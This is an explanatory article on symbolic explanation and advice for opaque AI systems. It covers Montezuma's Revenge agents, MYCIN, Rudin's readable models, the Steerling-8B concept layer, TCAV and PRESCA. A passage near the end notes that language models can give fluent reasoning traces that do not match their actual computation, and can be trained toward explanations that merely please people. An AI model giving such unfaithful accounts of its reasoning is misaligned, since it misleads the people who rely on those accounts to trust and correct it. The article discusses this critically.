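# Symbolic Explanations of Opaque Learned Systems, and Symbolic Advice to Them

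## What are symbolic explanations of opaque systems, and what is symbolic advice?

A symbolic explanation describes a machine's decision in discrete terms that people already understand, such as words, true-or-false facts, or rules built from such facts. In symbolic advice, a person uses the same sort of terms to tell a machine how to act. Both are hard to provide when the machine is an opaque system, meaning that people cannot directly read its internal states and computations. The usual example is a trained neural network, which turns inputs into outputs using long lists of numbers. Training sets those numbers, and nobody writes down what any of them means. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his research group at Arizona State University treat explanation and advice as two uses of a single interface made of symbols.

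### A room in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a game for the Atari 2600 home console. Researchers have long used it to test agents, which are programs that choose actions in an environment. The player guides a figure through a pyramid of rooms. In the first room, a skull patrols the floor between the figure and a key. According to *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (2022), the player loses a life by touching the skull, and must collect the key and open one of two doors to leave the room. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) divides the route to the key into five steps: down a ladder, down a rope, down another ladder, over the skull, and up a last ladder.

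Suppose a trained agent reaches the floor and jumps over the skull. Someone watching who asks "Why not walk left?" wants an explanation. Someone who tells the agent "Avoid the skull" before training begins is giving advice. The words "skull" and "left" appear nowhere in the agent's data. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the standard software for running these games, gives the screen as 160 pixels wide and 210 high, or 33,600 coloured pixels per image. The agent responds to each image with one of 18 joystick and button actions. Some researchers instead feed the agent the console's working memory, which is only 128 bytes. The facts a person cares about are stored in that memory, but reading them requires knowing where to look. For example, location 0x83 holds the number of the room the figure is in, and *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016)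 used it to map where its agents had been.

A symbol is a discrete term with a meaning people already share. A concept here is a symbol that is true or false of a situation, such as "skull on the left", "on a ladder" or "holding the key". Grounding links a concept to the machine states in which it holds. A trained classifier usually provides this link. It is a small program that takes in the pixels or bytes and returns yes or no. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) grounded ten concepts for each of two screens of this game by training classifiers on memory states where the concept held and states where it did not.

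Software can also find the game's objects by name. *OCAtari* (2023) detected the skull with 99.6 per cent precision and recall while an agent played at random, and with 100 per cent while either of two trained agents played. Turning an object's position into a concept such as "skull on the left" also requires deciding how near the skull must be to count, and a person and a programmer may choose different distances.

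### What the agent learns

The agent comes to jump through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in pursuit of reward. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, set out the standard formal version. A task consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ, which fixes how much future rewards count now. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Under a given policy, the value of taking an action is

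Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over every state s′ that could follow, and V(s′) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from s′ onwards.

If training has gone well, Q is higher for jumping than for walking left whenever the skull is close. That comparison is correct but useless to the person who asked the question, because Q combines the collision, the lost life and everything else that might happen later into one number. Some training methods adjust the policy directly without using Q, which leaves even less to inspect.

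### Explaining the jump after the fact

A post hoc explanation accounts for an existing decision or system without changing how the system decides. In the lecture slides *Explanations & Explainability*, Kambhampati observes that people ask one another for explanations when behaviour differs from what they expected, largely regardless of whether the behaviour was right. For example, people would want an explanation if a two-year-old correctly gave the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The expected alternative, here the walk to the left, is called the foil.

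For this foil, the program by Sreedharan and colleagues generates the explanation that moving left failed because the fact "skull not on left" was false. That fact is a precondition, which must hold for an action to be possible. The program finds it by building a partial symbolic model of the game from samples. The researchers also added an attack action to the game, so that a person could ask why the agent did not attack the skull. That foil works, but attacking with the skull on the left costs at least 500, compared with 20 for the agent's whole plan.

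Whether walking left is impossible or only loses the player a life depends on how the designer sets up the task. In the ordinary game the player has several lives, and the skull disappears after one collision. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) notes that even one spare life therefore makes the room much easier to leave. A player with a spare life can walk into the skull and carry on. The explanation "moving left fails" is true only if the designer has decided that a collision counts as failure, an assumption that the explanation leaves out.

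The common alternative to a symbolic answer is a saliency map, a picture marking the parts of an input that most influenced a decision. For the jump, it might highlight the skull. Kambhampati classes this as a "pointing" explanation and thinks it can work well enough for a single image, where one can point at a butterfly's stripes. In the skull room, the person would learn that the skull mattered but would still have to guess whether it was an obstacle or something to collect.

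### What an explanation can be about

Explanations of the same jump can concern quite different objects, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

Some explanations are about the task. "Walking left fails while the skull is there" describes the game and would hold for any player, human or machine. The answer from Sreedharan and colleagues is of this kind, but it describes the game as the agent's own model represents it. They draw their samples from that model, which may be a simulator or a learned network. They also assume that the agent's decision procedure is sound for its model. Without that assumption, a fact about the game need not be the agent's reason for acting as it does.

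Other explanations are about the policy's behaviour. For example, "When the skull is close on the left, the agent jumps" is a claim about what the agent does across many situations. Hayes and Shah wrote such summaries in 2017, using logical formulas to specify the states in which a robot controller takes a given action. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that these summaries are not meant to explain why the agent takes that action.

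An explanation can also describe the internal computation, that is, which numbers inside the network produced the jump and what those numbers encode. Saliency maps do a little of this, since they trace influence from the input to the decision, but they don't explain what happens in between.

The two explanations have different implications if the skull is removed from the room. The explanation about the task implies that walking left will now work. The explanation about behaviour doesn't tell us what the agent will do on an empty floor, so somebody has to watch it there. The network might keep jumping, because if the skull was present in every training episode, the jump may depend on the figure's position on the floor rather than on the skull. The statement about the task would still be true, but it would never have been the reason for the jump. Kambhampati lists soundness as one of the requirements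 on an explanation, meaning a guarantee that the stated reason is the real one, so the decision should change when that reason no longer holds. If the agent still jumps after the skull is removed, then explaining the jump by the skull fails this requirement.

What an explanation should describe depends on who is asking. Kambhampati distinguishes the debugger, who is willing to work in the machine's own terms to find out what it is doing, from the end user, who wants a comprehensible rationale without reading a manual. Someone who wants to get past the skull needs only facts about the game. An engineer who must decide whether the agent is safe in a room it has never encountered needs to know about the policy, and probably about the computation too.

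### What counts as advice

Najar and Chetouani define advice as teaching signals that a teacher can communicate without performing the task, which separates it from demonstration. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* uses one recorded playthrough and starts each training episode from a selected point along it. Someone had to play the game to make that recording, but a teacher can say "avoid the skull" without being able to play.

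Najar and Chetouani distinguish general advice, which a person can give before training and which makes sense on its own, from contextual advice, which depends on the moment it is given. "Avoid the skull" is general advice, while "Jump", said as the skull approaches, is contextual. A score between −1 and 1 for the action the agent has just taken is also contextual. The score is advice by their definition, but it is not symbolic, because it rates the action without indicating whether the skull had anything to do with the rating.

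Work by Hayes-Roth and colleagues around 1980 divides taking advice into five steps: receive the advice, convert it into an internal representation, convert that into a usable form, integrate it with what the system already has, and judge its value. For "avoid the skull", most of the difficulty is in the middle steps. The advice doesn't specify any of the 18 actions, so a program needs a grounding for "skull" and a way to turn "avoid" into a different reward or a ban on certain moves. Judging the advice also matters, because an agent with a life to spare may take longer to leave the room if it follows the tip than if it ignores it.

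Researchers wanted to give advice in this game because unaided trial and error did so badly. The chance of reaching the key is the product of the chances of the five steps, and an agent pressing buttons at random earns a reward about once in half a million time steps. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a standard learning algorithm still scored zero after more than 200 million frames. When the agent got extra reward for reaching hand-picked places in the room, it averaged 400 points and consistently left the room. This result shows the value of intermediate goals more than of language, because the agent was rewarded for locations and did not yet use the written commands. Agents could also make progress without advice. With a bonus for unfamiliar situations and no human hints, the agent in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*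 visited 15 rooms in 50 million frames, compared with two without the bonus.

### From the Advice Taker to learned representations

The idea of a machine that takes advice is almost as old as the field. McCarthy (1958), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program, the Advice Taker, whose behaviour would be "improvable merely by making statements to it". The adviser would need little or no knowledge of how the program worked. In McCarthy's example, the program is given the goal want(at(I, airport)), facts such as at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home), and rules about when one can walk or drive. It is to deduce from sixteen premises that walking to the car and then driving will achieve the goal, and then carry out the first action. He had not built the program, and he left open how it would select those sixteen premises from everything else in its memory.

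McCarthy preferred declarative sentences to commands, partly because the machine can work out their logical consequences. "The skull kills" also applies to routes that the adviser never thought of, whereas "jump" applies to only one moment. He also saw that in "nerve nets" and some other very general representations, a small and interesting change in behaviour cannot be expressed simply. For example, no single weight in a network corresponds to avoiding skulls.

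The first extended trial of explanation came in the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that reasoned with rules taken from human specialists. One of these, MYCIN, was built at Stanford to advise physicians on infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how it explained its reasoning. When the program asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. MYCIN then printed, in English, the rule it was working on: the organism was already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, and if the infection came from outside the hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8 on its scale of certainty) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again showed the goal that the rule served, and HOW showed the evidence. MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached some conclusion,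 which is close to the question about walking left. It did this by finding what had blocked the rules that would have led to that conclusion.

Clancey (2019) recalled that these projects treated explanation "as an obvious design requirement", but the MYCIN team's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, describes it as an early goal that was not a primary focus of the original design. The explanation facility grew out of a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a consultation program. The history also reports that MYCIN could show which rule it had used but contained no knowledge of why the rule was medically sound, which made its explanations weak for teaching.

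Even so, MYCIN had an advantage that networks lack. The same rule stated medical knowledge, could be used to predict what the program would do, and took part in the computation, so explaining the task also explained the program's behaviour and inner workings. Experts could correct the program through the same rules. Gorry, whose 1973 essay influenced the MYCIN team, wanted such programs to show their steps and facts so that an expert could correct them.

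When systems began to learn their own representations, people lost both explanation and advice. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that networks trained on raw Atari screens played better than humans in 29 of 49 games, but these networks had no rules that anyone could print or amend. They also learned a great deal that nobody could have told them, which counts against McCarthy's argument that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) trace many of modern AI's problems to the loss of both explanation and advice. Their position paper argues for this diagnosis without measuring it, but the loss itself is clear from the comparison with MYCIN.

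### Symbols for communication and symbols for reasoning

Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish two things that calls to bring symbols back can mean. A system might use symbols in its own reasoning, as MYCIN did. The agents in *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* do this in the skull room. They watch people play, form hypotheses such as collides(Joe, Skull) → FAILURE, where Joe is the figure's name, and use these hypotheses to learn. Alternatively, a system might compute in whatever way works best and use symbols only to exchange information with people. The subject here is symbols used for communication, which leaves open whether good reasoning needs symbols at all. Kambhampati and colleagues take no side on that question.

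Abstractions that a system forms for its own efficiency need not match any human word, so a machine could reason entirely in symbols and still be unintelligible to the person asking about the skull. Conversely, a network with no internal symbol for "skull" can take part in a conversation about skulls if somebody supplies the grounding. Language models make it easy to miss this difference between reasoning in symbols and communicating in them, because they read and write words but compute with lists of numbers in between, like any other network. A fluent explanation of why a model gave some answer may not describe that computation.

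## Why speak in symbols to a machine that may not think in them?

A person and an opaque system need some medium for exchanging explanations and advice. Kambhampati and colleagues consider three. People could learn the machine's internal representations, the two sides could exchange raw data such as images and video, or they could share symbols. The researchers reject relying on either of the first two and conclude that a system should offer a symbolic interface, whatever it uses for its own reasoning. This is why their paper's title includes the term "lingua franca", a common language for parties whose own languages differ.

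### The argument

Kambhampati and colleagues hold that interaction should be organised for people's benefit, so they should not have to adapt to the machine by learning its representations. This is a value judgement, and it carries less weight for engineers looking for faults than for end users.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about raw data. Kambhampati and colleagues call such data "space time signal tubes", meaning whatever a sensor records over a region and a period of time. A highlighted patch in one video frame is a very short tube, and a recording of a whole game is a long one. They claim that communicating only through these tubes puts an intolerable mental load on people once a task involves a sequence of decisions. In his slides, Kambhampati gives the example of someone explaining why he took an earlier flight. He could explain it in one sentence, but if he could use only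 recordings, he would have to play the relevant parts of a video of his life, and the listener would have to work out what mattered in them.

The skull room in Montezuma's Revenge shows another weakness of explaining by pointing. Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, note that the player's character can survive meeting a skull if he carries a sword. (PDDL is a standard language for describing actions by their preconditions and effects.) The full precondition for moving left is therefore "not next to the skull, or has a sword". Symbols can express the "not" and the "or" directly. A saliency map could highlight where on the screen the sword would appear, but it could not show that the sword is missing.

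Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that mental load may have led humans to evolve symbolic language, which is plausible but hard to test. They did not measure mental load. Kambhampati also concedes that someone who hears a symbolic explanation probably has to re-create the scene in their own mind, so words don't remove all the mental work. User studies of saliency maps are better evidence about mental load than the evolutionary story.

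The paper also gives a reason for using symbols that does not depend on load. It distinguishes the model that drives the agent's decisions, written Mᴿ, from the person's picture of the agent, written Mᴿₕ. People use this picture to judge what the agent is likely to do without advice, and so to decide what advice to give. An explanation works by correcting the picture. If a person thinks skulls are harmless, the useful explanation is the one that changes this belief. To find that explanation, the agent needs a representation, in the person's own terms, of what the person believes.

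Kambhampati and colleagues want a symbolic interface in addition to images, demonstrations and other media, so showing that images sometimes work better does not refute their position. It is still unclear how much a symbolic interface adds in a given task, and whether people can rely on it.

### Tacit and explicit tasks

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. Almost anyone can recognise a friend's face, but few could write instructions that would let a stranger do it. Researchers call this tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can and do write down, such as the rules of a game, a plan for a rescue mission or a tax law.

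The argument for symbols is much stronger for explicit tasks, because people have already agreed on the words and often designed the task around them. A statute, for example, consists of conditions and consequences, so someone who wants to contest a decision made under it needs to know which condition the decision was based on. Kambhampati remarks that explanations in law are often meant to be symbolic. His group works mostly on explicit tasks such as mission planning, so its experience is weak evidence about tacit ones.

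The same difference affects advice. A common way to teach an agent without words is to show a person two recordings of its behaviour and ask which is better. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that this can in theory convey preferences about either kind of task, but call it "wildly cumbersome" for explicit ones. To teach "avoid the skull" this way, a person would have to judge enough pairs for the learner to rule out every other difference between the preferred recordings and the rejected ones.

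Pointing and showing often work better for tacit skills. Kambhampati and colleagues don't dispute this, but they add that people tend to invent words even for these skills. Basketball players say "pick and roll" for a move in which one player blocks a defender and then runs towards the basket. A coach can call for the move by name, but nobody learns its timing from the name. Similarly, a sentence can convey that the skull in the skull room is dangerous, but a demonstration is probably the better way to teach when to jump.

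Pointing can also fail even on a single image. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with one map of the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and another for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. They show which parts of the image affected the network's output, but not why one label scored higher than the other.

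### Should the system be readable from the start?

Rudin's objection also applies to symbolic explanations. She argues that when decisions seriously affect people's lives, developers should stop explaining opaque models and build models that people can read directly. Her main argument is about fidelity, which is how often an explanatory model gives the same output as the system it imitates. If fidelity were perfect, the explanation could replace the original. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is wrong.

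Even a model that reproduces every output of another may compute them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a tool that used only those two could produce the same pattern. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through these correlations.

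She offers an alternative model that consists of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain a mistake.

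An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by searching for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard in general, but took less than a minute on the Florida data.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models in certain high-stakes uses wherever a readable model performs equally well. As a weaker option, she proposes requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, discusses a version of the ban in which the deployer must prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. The review says this rule would probably keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions almost entirely.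 Rudin warns that if governments applied the ban too broadly, companies might withdraw from areas where machine learning could benefit society.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, while being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data improved it significantly. She acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some readability into those models too. COMPAS is also an awkward example for an argument about neural networks. Rudin attributes its opacity to its owner's secrecy, and its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it.

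In the skull room, the agent isn't given "skull on the left" as a feature. Sreedharan and Kambhampati reply that a system confined to human concepts can do no better than those concepts allow, so its performance suffers if the designers leave out a fact that matters. When people use the vocabulary only for explanation, a missing concept harms some explanations but doesn't affect performance. The agent can also detect the gap by testing the person's alternative plan in its own model. If the plan fails and no available concept accounts for the failure, the agent can ask for more concepts. Sreedharan and Kambhampati concede that a system confined to human concepts has one clear advantage, a guarantee that it really considers the features it displays.

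The two sides are partly defending different kinds of explanation. Sreedharan and Kambhampati think post hoc symbolic models are best suited to preference accounts, which give reasons why one course of action is better than another. People can check those reasons without knowing how the agent found its plan. Rudin wants a process account, which describes how the system reached its decision. Rudin's objection still holds for a defendant who suspects that race affected a risk score, because that defendant needs a process account.

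### A language model with named concepts inside

Until recently, the three-rule model seemed to offer little to anyone building a system that writes text. The company Guide Labs has tried to extend the idea of a readable design to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion adjustable parameters.

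To build a vocabulary, the team first had a language model tag 44 million short passages with words and phrases. Software grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, ranging from broad topics to tones of writing. A second, smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus with these concepts. Steerling learned to fill in hidden words in this corpus while also predicting the labels.

The readable part sits just before the output. A language model normally condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and compares h with a stored list W for each candidate word y to get that word's score. Steerling splits h into three parts:

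h = k + u + ε

score(y) = k·W + u·W + ε·W

Here k is a weighted sum of the vectors for named concepts, u is a similar sum for concepts that the model formed without labels, and ε is the remainder. Engineers can see exactly how much each concept added to a word's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept by editing the numbers, without retraining.

This exactness guarantees little by itself, because ε includes whatever the concepts miss, which makes the sum correct every time. The split is informative only if ε is small and the names are accurate, so Madsen and colleagues trained the model to rely less on ε. In the finished model, concepts account for 0.876 of the score on their measure. But that measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, and Steerling has three times as many unnamed ones, so the figure doesn't show how much of the output people can trace to a named concept.

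Annotators saw the words most typical of a concept and rated how well various labels fitted them. Across 34 concepts, the machine-written labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people. In an earlier round covering 100 concepts, however, 17 per cent of responses judged the word list incoherent or noisy. Both rounds tested the concept library rather than how Steerling uses it. A concept can also encode information that its label doesn't mention, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender.

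Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison can't isolate how readability affects performance, because the models differ in so many other ways. They also trained families of smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation, and concluded that the layer reduces performance only slightly and that the loss does not grow with scale. The smallest models complicate that conclusion, because the concept layer made up about 89 per cent of the parameters at the lowest size and only about 4 per cent in Steerling. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this handicap for the small models probably makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

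Steerling weakens the claim that readable designs are limited to small tables of data. It also supports part of Sreedharan and Kambhampati's reply, because the designers had to add unnamed concepts to capture what their vocabulary left out. The layers that determine which concepts are active remain opaque. The concept layer could show that "Mediterranean cuisine" raised the score of the word "olive", but not how the network identified the passage as being about cooking. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

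### When people have no word for it

A machine's own abstractions may not match human words, so Kambhampati and colleagues want the symbols to come from people. Sreedharan and Kambhampati add that many symbolic models, each built on different facts, can fit the same set of states and moves, so even a correct model may rest on facts that mean nothing to the user.

Taking symbols from people has a drawback, because the explanation becomes an approximation in someone else's terms. When a concept is missing, the system can usually ask the user for it, but if the system outperforms every human, people may not have the concept either. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the machine would then have to teach people new concepts, as tutoring software does, and mention, as a first step, research on what the chess program AlphaZero learned. This concession brings back a mild form of the option they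 began by rejecting, in which people learn the machine's representations.

### What language models change

Language models accept instructions and give reasons in ordinary words, so they provide a common vocabulary for everyday subjects with far less effort than collecting concepts one at a time. But the 2021 argument also requires the words to be tied to the model that drives the system's decisions. A language model asked to narrate the skull game can use general knowledge of video games to give a sensible reason for the jump, without any access to the agent that jumped.

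The same problem arises when a language model explains its own answer. Madsen and colleagues point out that standard training does nothing to make the written reasons match the computation, so even a detailed reasoning trace may be plausible but made up. Kambhampati's slides include a warning against training systems on whichever explanations make people happy, and list GPT-3 and ChatGPT under it. An explanation must also still address what the person expects. A fluent general account of the game won't help an observer whose only mistake is to think that skulls are harmless. Advice has a similar problem, since a model that can restate "avoid the skull" perfectly may still walk into it.

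Language models challenge the distinction between symbols for communication and symbols for reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues wondered in a footnote whether that distinction would disappear once machines had a symbolic side of their own, since philosophers have long argued that language shapes human thought. A model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back before answering may be using words for both purposes. People can test this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

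## How are a person's words tied to a machine's internal states?

A person and a machine can both use the phrase "skull on the left" only after someone builds a classifier for it. Engineers can write the classifier by hand if they know where the state stores the skull's position. More often they train it on examples, so people can define the concept by picking out cases of it without stating a rule.

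### From a word to a classifier

The engineers first ask users which words they need. Someone then labels states in which a word's concept holds and states in which it doesn't. A training program adjusts a classifier until its answers match the labels. Finally, the engineers run the classifier on labelled states held out of training and count the mistakes.

A bad classifier can still have high accuracy. If the skull is on the left in 2 per cent of states, a program that always returns "no" is right 98 per cent of the time. The engineers therefore need to count missed cases and false alarms separately, because they cause different problems later. If the classifier misses the skull, an agent that is supposed to avoid it gets no warning, while a false alarm can lead to an explanation that blames a skull that wasn't there.

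The engineers also choose the classifier's input. A classifier that takes the raw state of the game, such as the screen image or the console's memory, ties the word to a situation in the game, so the same classifier would work for any agent that plays it. Sreedharan and colleagues grounded their concepts for Montezuma's Revenge this way. Questions about how an agent reaches its decisions need a classifier that takes the agent's activations, the lists of numbers that represent its network's state partway through a computation, because this ties the word to something inside the agent.

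### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a way to find a person's concepts in a network's activations. It works on a trained network without changing it.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when a network labels a picture "zebra". She collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs them through the network, and records the activations at one layer. If the layer has m activations, each photograph becomes a point in m-dimensional space. A linear classifier finds a flat boundary that separates the striped photographs from the random ones. The concept activation vector, v, is an arrow of length one at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

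The analyst then measures how the output changes when the activations move slightly along the arrow. Write f(x) for the activations that picture x produces at the layer, and h for the network's zebra score as a function of those activations. The sensitivity to stripes is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where the gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each of the m numbers. For example, take a layer with only two numbers, a gradient of (2, −1) and a stripes arrow of (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small move towards "striped" raises the zebra score.

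The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. The size of S does not affect this share, so a concept that raises the zebra score by a tiny amount in every picture still gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.

Any two sets of photographs will yield a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They accept a concept only if a statistical test rules out an average score of 0.5. In one network, "dotted" scored high for zebras at one layer but failed this test.

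Users can test concepts that nobody considered when training the network. Kim and colleagues used only 30 photographs per concept from an image search and found that "arms" mattered more to the label "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. Earlier researchers had generated a picture of a dumbbell from what a network had learned, and the picture included an arm. Kim and colleagues also found that "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron".

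They also tried TCAV on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). For level 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease, which is consistent with this error. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1. TCAV offers no way to do this, though engineers can now edit concepts inside some language models.

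### Why a readable concept may go unused

A classifier may be able to read a concept from a network even though the concept has no effect on the network's output. For example, suppose the two-number layer belongs to an agent that plays Montezuma's Revenge. The first number tracks the distance to the skull, the second tracks which room the figure is in, and the score for jumping has a gradient of (3, 0). A classifier can read the room perfectly from the second number, and its arrow is (0, 1). But the sensitivity is 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so the room has no influence on the score for jumping.

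Networks can easily contain information they don't use, because each layer passes on much of what it receives. A classifier can even find the skull in the raw screen image before anyone has trained an agent. High accuracy on activations shows only that information about the concept reaches that layer in a form a simple classifier can extract. Kim and colleagues found that their classifiers identified colours well at every layer of an image network and identified objects more accurately in the higher layers. These results show where the information is available, but not whether the network's output depends on it.

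To check dependence, Kim and colleagues built a case where they could find the right answer by other means. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them. For one network, the caption always named the right object. For the others, random words replaced some captions, at a different rate for each network. A network could learn to classify from the object, the caption or both. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, reasoning that accuracy would stay high only if a network had relied on the object.

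For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, even the one whose captions were always correct, and the TCAV scores showed the same pattern. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the object as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the object rose too.

Saliency maps did badly on the same question. Fifty online workers looked at maps from two of the networks and rated how important the object and the caption were. The workers' ratings were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

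This is good evidence that TCAV can detect dependence, but it comes from only three classes of picture and an unusually clear choice between two clues. Removing the caption is also a bigger change than a tiny nudge along an arrow, and the two tests may disagree in messier cases. An arrow can also represent more than its label. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The "CEO" arrow probably also represented the suits and ties in its example photographs.

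### When the system lacks the word

TCAV requires someone to supply examples, and none may be available for a new concept in a game or simulator. A system may turn out to need a new concept when a search for an explanation fails, or when a user asks for something the system has no concept for. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents PRESCA, a system built to handle such requests.

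They tested it in a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft on a 7-by-7 grid. The agent has to drop a ladder at a target. It can pick up planks and make a ladder at a crafting station, or it can enter a storage area, take a broken ladder and repair it at the station. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the system has no concept for "in storage area", and the user can't read the agent's encoding of the state.

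The simplest solution would be to show the user random states and ask which ones are in the storage area. This requires a lot of labelling when the concept is rare. If only 5 per cent of states were in the storage area, the user would have to label about 2,000 states to provide 100 positive examples.

PRESCA asks the user how the new concept relates to one the system already has. In this game, the agent can pick up a broken ladder only inside the storage area. So if "has broken ladder" changes from false to true, the agent must have been in the storage area just before. PRESCA lets the agent wander at random, waits for this change, and saves the preceding state as an example of being in the storage area. It collects 40 of these "seeds", and the user doesn't have to label any of them.

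The seeds all come from the moment before a pick-up, so they cover only a small part of what "in storage area" means. To find more varied examples, PRESCA assumes that if a concept holds in one state, it most likely holds in states a few actions away. Soni and colleagues call this assumption locality. The program takes short random walks from the seeds and has the user label the states along the way until it has 100 positive examples. For negative examples, it relies on rarity, the assumption that a concept is false in most states, and has the user label randomly drawn states until it has 200 negatives. It then trains a classifier on the labelled images.

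The job is harder if the system starts with only the concept "has ladder". The agent could have got its ladder from planks or from a broken ladder, and the change to "has ladder" doesn't show which. PRESCA then has to learn "has broken ladder" first and use it to find states in the storage area. To reduce the labeling needed for these intermediate concepts, the user draws boxes around the concept in images, 15 boxes per concept. Software searches other images for similar patches and labels them. Some of these labels are wrong, so PRESCA tracks how often the resulting classifier leads to good seeds. When the success rate drops, it relies more on labels from the user.

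Once PRESCA has a classifier for the storage area, it subtracts 2 points from the agent's reward whenever the agent visits a state that the classifier marks as "in storage area". The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.0045 points at each step. Soni and colleagues also gave a bonus of 2 points for picking up the broken ladder, so that the best strategy without the user's preference would always go through the storage area.

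| Concept known at the start | Links to "in storage area" | Labels with boxes allowed | Boxes drawn | Labels without boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has broken ladder | 1 | 303 | none needed | not applicable |
| has ladder | 2 | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| ladder at target | 3 | 382 | 30 | 689 |

In every setting, the trained agent delivered the ladder on all ten maps and stayed out of the storage area. An ordinary agent, trained on the original reward, also delivered the ladder every time but always went through the storage area.

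The table shows that boxes reduce the number of labels needed, but not how many labels the causal link saves, because Soni and colleagues did not run a version that asked about random states or one that asked the user to compare recordings of behaviour. Still, the settings called for 300 labelled examples of the target concept, so few of the 303 answers can have been wasted. The more serious weakness is that the "user" was a program that always answered correctly. People make mistakes over 300 images, and they may find it hard to say where a storage area ends.

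The assumptions also suit this game better than some others. "Skull on the left" can stop being true within moments as the skull patrols, so neighbouring states would be a poorer source of examples. The assumption that concepts are rare matters less, since a common concept would appear often enough in random states anyway. Random wandering is a bigger obstacle, because it reaches the key in Montezuma's Revenge so rarely that collecting 40 seeds for a concept that precedes "holding the key" would take around 20 million time steps. The user also has to know the causal link, unless the system already has a symbolic model of the task.

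PRESCA keeps each new concept in the shared vocabulary, so later users benefit from the effort spent learning it. This works best for words that people apply consistently. Habibi, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *What Do You Mean?*, studied 36 people who discussed the meaning of words with a conversational program. In one scripted scenario, the program linked a "good activity" for a visiting friend to "thrilling", then mentioned that the friend loved baking. Participants revised their definitions in response to such suggestions, especially when the program brought up the social situation. A classifier for "good" could therefore become outdated during a conversation, while one for "in storage area" should be more stable.

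### Letting a language model define the words

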